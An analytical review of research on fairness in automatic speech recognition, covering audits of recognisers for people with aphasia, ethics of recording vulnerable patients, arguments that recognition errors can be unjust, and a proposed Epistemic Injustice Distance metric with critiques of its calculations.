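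People may want different things from the same recording. Some participants who were earlier in recovery or still in speech therapy were interested in a transcript with less cleanup as a record of their progress. Mei and colleagues add that a doctor diagnosing aphasia may need the repetitions. Participants also wanted to choose between types of transcript. Choi and other co-authors have since argued that scoring everyone by one convention is unjust.

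"Stakeholder-driven" overstates the participants' role in the aphasia audit. They chose from versions that the researchers had written, and they didn't choose the recordings or the services. Six people from one support group are also too few to represent everyone with aphasia, and people with severe aphasia may be less able to complete an online survey. The participants' choice made little difference to the measured gap (see the last rows of the table), but it is probably more useful to companies deciding what their software should produce by default.

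In *Perspective*, a paper Choi did not co-write, Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of listening to users to AI tools that write doctors' notes. They want audits to continue after release, much as regulators monitor medicines already on sale. Continued audits would help with a weakness of the aphasia audit, its age. The audit's team collected the transcripts in October 2023, posted a preprint in June 2025 and published the paper in June 2026. By then, Google had released two newer versions of its model.

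### Recording vulnerable patients

Choi, Cho and Nowenstein published the Protected Entities Ethics Checklist (PEEC) in the *Journal of Speech, Language, and Hearing Research* in 2026. The checklist is for researchers who record vulnerable clinical populations, including speakers of languages that speech technology serves poorly. They argue that existing guidelines rarely address clinical vulnerability, linguistic diversity and new speech technology together. They also connect protecting participants to fairness, because how researchers collect recordings affects the biases of systems trained on them.

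Speech data carries serious privacy risks. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues point out that a clinical speech dataset may include cognitive test scores, the date an impairment began and details of surgery. Removing names may not be enough in a small language community, where a listener could recognise the voice. Disguising the voice can lower the quality of the recording, and clinical researchers often need to measure the voice's pitch and rhythm. Informed consent is therefore very important, but some patients have a condition that makes a consent form hard to understand.

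*Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health*, published in 2025, surveys existing datasets on mental health and neurological disorders and ends with an ethics checklist similar to PEEC. PEEC is probably more distinctive for its attention to linguistic diversity than for being a checklist.

In May 2026, Choi's publication list still had ClinSpeech, the planned benchmark for clinical conversations, in preparation. It also had Teleki's audit of how American universities govern AI under submission to FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The list may be out of date, since it also had the aphasia audit under submission to FAccT, which published that paper in June.

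### Adoption and cost

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues published completed datasheets for the five popular datasets, but they filled these in themselves, so the datasheets show how the form works but aren't evidence that dataset makers have adopted it. Lin and colleagues' survey of more than 400 studies treats governance as one of three main approaches to fairness in speech technology. Interest in the subject is therefore wide, but this is little evidence of how many teams fill in a datasheet.

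There is better evidence that companies adopt academic practices when these are procedures they can program. OpenAI based Whisper's text-cleaning program on steps from Koenecke's 2020 audit of racial disparities. Mei and colleagues then used OpenAI's program, with additions, in their own audit. One team's cleaning choices can therefore become the default for others. Mei and colleagues have published their code, which may do more to spread their method than the written advice.

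The full datasheet, including Gebru's general questions, has more than 80 items. That is a lot for a small team, but many answers are easy to write down during recording and hard to recover later. The authors couldn't answer some questions about the five popular datasets because only the makers had the information.

Some improvements to an audit take much more work than others. Scoring the same transcripts under five conventions takes little more than computer time, so even a small team could do it. Checking by hand is laborious. Mei and colleagues checked 3,425 files for problems such as stray interviewer speech, and reviewed another 1,198 to find 56 hallucinations.

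Recruiting enough speakers may be the hardest part. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to study narrower groups, and they calculate how many people this takes. To detect a 10-point gap when speakers' error rates typically vary by 15 points, an auditor needs about 35 speakers in each group. A comparison group and five types of aphasia would require 210 people, or 420 if the auditor also splits each group by gender. Collecting more recordings from the same people helps only a little.

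The aphasia audit included 12 people with global aphasia, 19 with Wernicke's and 32 with conduction aphasia. It takes fewer speakers to detect a larger gap, so the 23-point gap between global aphasia and the comparison group is fairly reliable. The finding that Whisper ranked last for global aphasia is much less certain.

Herron and colleagues also recommend averaging each person's error rate before averaging the group, so that talkative people don't count for more. Mei and colleagues' main figures pool all the words in a group, but they also ran a model that accounts for differences between individual participants. The effect of aphasia remains in that model, at 9 points compared with 6.6 in the main regression. The main regression also puts the error rate 4.9 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, but the other model finds a difference of only 1 point, which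 isn't significant. Only 38 participants were African American, so the audit can't establish whether race affects the error rate.

Herron and colleagues suggest that it can make sense to leave out extreme speakers when a group is small, because one unusual person can distort the average. This would be risky in an audit of speech recognition for people with aphasia, because the extreme speakers may be those with the most severe impairments, whom the software fails most. An auditor could report the results both with and without them.

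## Arguments about why recognition errors can be unjust

Audits can measure how much worse a recogniser does for some speakers, but they can't settle whether the difference is unjust. Many products suit some customers better than others without wronging anyone. Anna Choi and the philosopher Hoon Choi, of Kangwon National University in South Korea, published their answer to this question in October 2025.

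### From neutral sorting to disrespect

Choi and Choi distinguish two meanings of "discriminate". Discriminate₁ is morally neutral sorting, such as matching a sound to a word, and no recogniser could work without it. Discriminate₂ is wrongful discrimination, which reinforces a social hierarchy. A recogniser trained mostly on one dialect will make more errors on others. Choi and Choi argue that this disparity becomes wrongful when the errors are systematic and fall mainly on groups that already face prejudice.

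In their view, recognition errors can be unjust because they are disrespectful. They imagine a system that is 95% accurate for speakers of "standard" dialects and 70% accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the gap is systematic and persistent, they think it signals that some voices are less worthy of recognition.

It also matters how easily people can change the trait that the system handles badly. A recogniser that fails when someone has a cold does little lasting harm. An accent is different because listeners hear it at once, it is often part of a person's identity, and it takes a lot of effort to change.

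Choi and Choi borrow the idea of compounding injustice from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman. An injustice compounds when a new decision builds on an old inequality. If employers already look down on a dialect, a recogniser that garbles it in a video interview further disadvantages the people who speak it. The employer may not notice, because the recogniser only supplies the text that a person or another program then judges.

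*Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for one step in this chain. It found that viewers rated speakers lower when the subtitles contained recognition errors, and that this penalty did not differ between accent groups when the subtitles were equally good. Speakers whose accents cause more errors would therefore be rated lower, even if viewers had no prejudice against the accent itself.

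### Disrespect without intent

Choi and Choi argue that a company that trains its recogniser on whatever speech is cheapest to collect can be disrespectful "even without deliberate intent", because it is effectively telling some users that nobody built the technology with them in mind. They see the disrespect in collecting data mainly from "standard" dialects, keeping quiet about gaps in performance, and leaving users to adapt.

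The argument that recognition errors can be unjust is most convincing when the company knows its system works less well for some users. The gap may be an honest oversight until someone measures it, but a company that neither reduces nor discloses it once an audit has made it public has decided how much those users matter, whether or not it is hostile to them.

This argument is less convincing when the speech is very hard to recognise. A company could work hard to recognise the least intelligible d/Deaf and hard of hearing speakers and still not close the gap. Its respect for these users would then depend more on whether it warns them and offers another way to complete the task.

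Choi and Choi also describe disrespect as treating people as just examples of a category. This description fits a program that predicts crime from a person's background better than it fits a speech recogniser, which usually doesn't classify the speaker. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the message that a persistent gap sends.

### The cost in time

Error rates also don't measure a harm that Choi and Choi call "temporal taxation", the extra time that some speakers spend repeating and correcting themselves. Two people may both order a pizza by voice, one in 30 seconds and the other in three minutes. An audit that counts only completed orders would not show this difference.

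Choi and Choi estimate that recognition errors could take more than 180 hours a year from someone who uses voice systems at work. They assume that a speaker needs 10 to 15 seconds to notice each error, repeat the words and check the result, and that this adds two to three minutes to a five-minute call. In their example, a worker with 20 voice interactions a day loses 30 to 45 minutes daily.

None of these inputs was measured. The only measurement behind them is the racial gap in Koenecke's 2020 audit, which doesn't show how many errors people choose to correct. Two to three extra minutes per call implies about 12 corrections, and that number could easily be wrong. The annual total is also at the top of its range, since 30 to 45 minutes a day over 240 working days comes to 120 to 180 hours. The conference slides by Choi and Choi give a higher figure of about 200 hours, but describe the work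 as "conceptual analysis, not empirical evidence".

The evidence that people do this extra work is stronger than the evidence of how long it takes. In *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of users' experiences with speech recognition, 82.8% of participants reported repeating themselves, 72.9% speaking louder and 71.3% slowing down. One described using a "white voice" with Siri. Among participants in Tucson, who were mostly Native American, 80% reported abandoning the technology. To measure the extra time, researchers would have to time different speakers doing the same task, which Choi and Choi recommend.

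They describe two related harms. Repeated failures break up what a person is trying to say, so a caller's explanation of a billing mistake shrinks to "BILL. WRONG. FORTY. DOLLARS. JANUARY." The system also controls the pace, because it can interrupt or require the caller to repeat something again, while the caller can't ask it to slow down or listen differently.

Choi and Choi want regulators to measure time and effort as well as accuracy, for example in the audits of hiring software that New York City requires. They also want recognisers to accommodate varied speech by default, just as buildings have ramps, so that users don't have to ask. They argue that a company exploits speakers of a dialect if it uses their recordings to improve a product that still works badly for them.

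*Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) cites Choi and Choi, among others, when it describes speech recognition as a filter that lets fluent speakers through and leaves other speakers "stuck at the gate".

### Scoring as an epistemic injustice

In *Beyond Single Ground Truth* (2026), Choi, Teleki and colleagues argue that the usual way of counting errors, which Choi and Choi took for granted, can itself be unjust. They criticize "reference monism", the practice of scoring everyone against one transcription convention as though it gave the only correct transcript.

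In the example from Choi's exam slides, full cleaning cut a speaker's 15 words to eight. A recogniser that reproduced all 15 would have seven extra words against the cleaned transcript, an error rate of 88%.

The authors call this an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads people to believe a speaker less than they should. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make sense of an experience because society has excluded them from shaping its shared concepts. Her main example of the second is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women had no common name for it.

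Choi, Teleki and colleagues apply the idea of hermeneutical injustice to transcription. Clinicians have detailed conventions for recording the pauses, repetitions and sound errors in aphasic speech, because these help with diagnosis. Speech recognition benchmarks mostly use clean transcripts, which omit these features. The researchers call this mismatch a "hermeneutical gap" and attribute it to the transcription convention rather than the speaker. Because better conventions already exist, they consider the failure to use them wilful ignorance.

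One difficulty is that word error rate scores the software. If a verbatim system scores poorly against a clean transcript, this counts against its maker, and the speaker may never hear about it. Speakers are more likely to be harmed later, because developers who compete on clean transcripts have a reason to build systems that delete disfluencies. A clinician may then receive a transcript without the evidence needed for a diagnosis. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

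It is also unclear that a clean transcript fails to recognise what people with aphasia contribute, since participants in the aphasia audit's survey preferred one. The authors do distinguish evaluating a system from deciding what it should show its users. But the clinical conventions come from people who study aphasia, so they don't necessarily represent the speakers' own view either. The authors acknowledge this in a footnote about conventions that researchers develop for other communities.

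### Measuring the cost of one convention

The study measured the problem using about nine hours of AphasiaBank recordings from 59 people: 29 comparison speakers, 18 with fluent aphasia and 12 with non-fluent aphasia. Human transcribers at Rev produced three reference transcripts of each recording: verbatim, non-verbatim and legal. The legal transcript keeps hedges such as "I think" but changes "I was go– going" to "I was going".

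The team scored seven configurations of speech recognisers against all three. Five were modes of Rev AI's own software, and the others were Whisper large-v3 and CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned to keep disfluencies. The same output from Rev AI v2's verbatim mode had an error rate of 9.81% against the verbatim transcripts and 17.38% against the non-verbatim ones. Most of the difference came from correctly transcribed disfluencies, which counted as insertions against the non-verbatim transcripts.

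The authors then define Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID) for a group of speakers:

EID = WER under the enforced convention − lowest WER under any accepted convention

They treat non-verbatim transcription as the enforced convention because most benchmarks use it. For the verbatim mode of Rev AI v2, this gives:

| Group | Enforced WER (non-verbatim) | Lowest WER | EID (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
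| Comparison speakers | 8.76% | 4.03% (verbatim) | 4.73 |
| Fluent aphasia | 26.06% | 13.92% (legal) | 12.14 |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 30.44% | 17.53% (verbatim) | 12.91 |

The convention's penalty is 8.18 points larger for speakers with non-fluent aphasia (12.91) than for comparison speakers (4.73). The authors treat this difference as evidence of hermeneutical injustice.

In the same figures, EID leaves out most of the gap between these two groups, which is 21.68 points under the non-verbatim convention. Choosing the most favourable convention for each group removes 8.18 points. The remaining 13.50 points do not come from the choice of convention.

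The non-verbatim mode of Rev AI v3 is an even clearer case. Its EID is zero for every group because it performs best under the enforced convention. Yet its error rate is 21.61% for speakers with non-fluent aphasia and 7.77% for comparison speakers, a gap of 13.84 points. The paper says that in such cases all groups are "equally well-served by the matching convention", which is hard to reconcile with that gap. It also points out that a system that returned a blank page for everyone would have an EID of zero. EID is useful for measuring the effect of a convention, but a low value doesn't show that a system is fair.

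Scores suffer when the software's style doesn't match the reference transcript, whether that transcript is clean or verbatim, and people with more disfluencies lose more in both cases. If a benchmark enforced verbatim transcripts, for example, the non-verbatim modes of Rev AI v2 and v3 would lower scores for speakers with non-fluent aphasia by 9.12 and 9.76 points more than for comparison speakers.

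The worked figures also don't follow the formal definition, which takes the lowest error rate for each utterance and then averages. They use the lowest rate for each group instead. Choosing the best convention for each utterance can only lower the error rate or leave it the same, so with the same averaging, the EIDs would be at least as large as the published ones, and the zeros would probably disappear. The difference between groups could grow or shrink.

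One published result also looks wrong. For the legal mode of Rev AI v3, the authors report that the non-verbatim convention penalizes comparison speakers 1.37 points more than speakers with non-fluent aphasia, the only reversal in the study. They explain it by suggesting that fluent speakers hedge more. But their table gives a gap between the groups of 15.26 points under the non-verbatim convention and 14.45 under the legal one, which implies that the penalty is 0.81 points larger for speakers with aphasia.

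### Ties to Rev AI

Choi did part of this work during the internship at Rev AI, where co-author Miguel del Rio works. The company supplied the transcribers and most of the configurations. The paper discloses the internship and the affiliation, but its discussion of limitations doesn't cover how these ties might affect the results.

Rev researchers McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) had already warned, in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, that transcripts made by Rev probably favour Rev's software slightly, because both draw on the same pool of transcribers. The new study is therefore weak evidence that Rev AI is better than Whisper. The bias matters less for the main finding, which compares one system's output with different reference transcripts, but it may still exaggerate how well each Rev mode matches its own convention. CrisperWhisper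 doesn't follow the pattern, since it scored better against the legal transcripts (26.20%) than the verbatim ones (29.67%).

The authors do discuss some limitations. They used only one collection of recordings and three conventions, and their groups were small. They recommend further statistical tests, which matter particularly for the 12 people with non-fluent aphasia. They haven't tried EID on dialects, children's speech or second-language speakers, though they expect the argument to apply there.

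### Reporting a range

Choi, Teleki and colleagues propose replacing the single word error rate (WER) with a "WER-Range", from the lowest to the highest rate under the accepted conventions. For Rev AI v2 in verbatim mode, the range would be 9.81–17.38%. They reject an average because it would hide the spread. For example, ranges of 10–14% and 5–19% both average 12%.

A range alone can mislead too. CrisperWhisper has the narrowest range in the study, 4.45 points, because it does poorly under every convention. The paper also suggests listing each rate with its convention, which is more useful to a customer who already knows what kind of transcript they need.

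Human transcription is the main cost, and McNamara and colleagues estimate that a second reference transcript would roughly double it. Choi, Teleki and colleagues hope to save money by using simple rules to turn one verbatim transcript into the other versions, but the earlier results suggest that rules are a poor substitute for a second human transcript. On 16 hours of podcasts, OpenAI's service had an error rate of 11.21% against verbatim transcripts. Removing fillers, repetitions and similar features by rule reduced the rate only to 9.23%. Accepting either of two human transcripts wherever they differed reduced it to 5.45%, though this method can count real errors as correct when one of the transcribers made the same mistake.

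The paper therefore proposes starting small. Every published error rate could name its transcription convention, which takes no extra work. Benchmark makers could then transcribe 10–20% of their recordings in several ways, and pay for more only if the resulting error rates varied widely or earlier evidence suggested that a group was sensitive to the convention. This plan is sensible whether or not the present practice is an epistemic injustice.

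### Letting users choose the transcript

*SpeechSpectrum* (2026) extends the idea from scoring to the transcript. Choi, Teleki and colleagues arrange transcripts along a spectrum with eight reference points, from one that records laughter and tone of voice to a list of keywords, and argue that users should choose among them. Rev had already built a simpler version, a speech recogniser with a "verbatimicity" setting that runs from zero to one, which it described in *Reverb* (2024).

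The team recruited 52 people from their academic and professional networks, showed them four versions of legal, medical and business transcripts, and asked which version best supported each of six tasks. Participants favoured verbatim text for judging whether a defendant seemed confident, and strongly preferred bullet points for finding the action items from a meeting. They had no clear preference when checking how long a patient's chest pain had lasted. These choices are good evidence that one style doesn't suit every task, but they don't show whether people answered more accurately with the version they preferred.

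The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 to choose while playing the role of each of the 52 participants. The model's top choice matched the participants' top choice on only three of the six tasks, and on some tasks it gave nearly every persona the same answer. The personas contained only a few facts about professional background, so this was a limited test of whether a model could choose for a particular person.

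The reader of a transcript and the speaker may want different things. A judge who chooses the verbatim transcript to assess a defendant's confidence may mistake a stutter or aphasia for doubt. That would be a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, caused by the same disfluencies that help a clinician. Giving "the user" control over the transcript doesn't resolve this conflict when the user is the judge.

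### A second measure on the leaderboard

*Beyond Single Ground Truth* criticises the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking on the AI platform Hugging Face, for using word error rate as its only measure of quality. On 2 December 2026, the leaderboard added a second measure, which checks whether a transcript preserves exact values such as email addresses, dates and account numbers (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026, *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*).

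The new test has 300 workplace recordings with 1,482 such values. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. A language model scores the transcripts and accepts a value in any form a reader could recover it from, so the test tolerates some differences in style. The test helps auditors avoid relying on word error rate alone. It doesn't address the choice between verbatim and clean transcripts, because an email address is the same whether or not the speaker stumbled over it.
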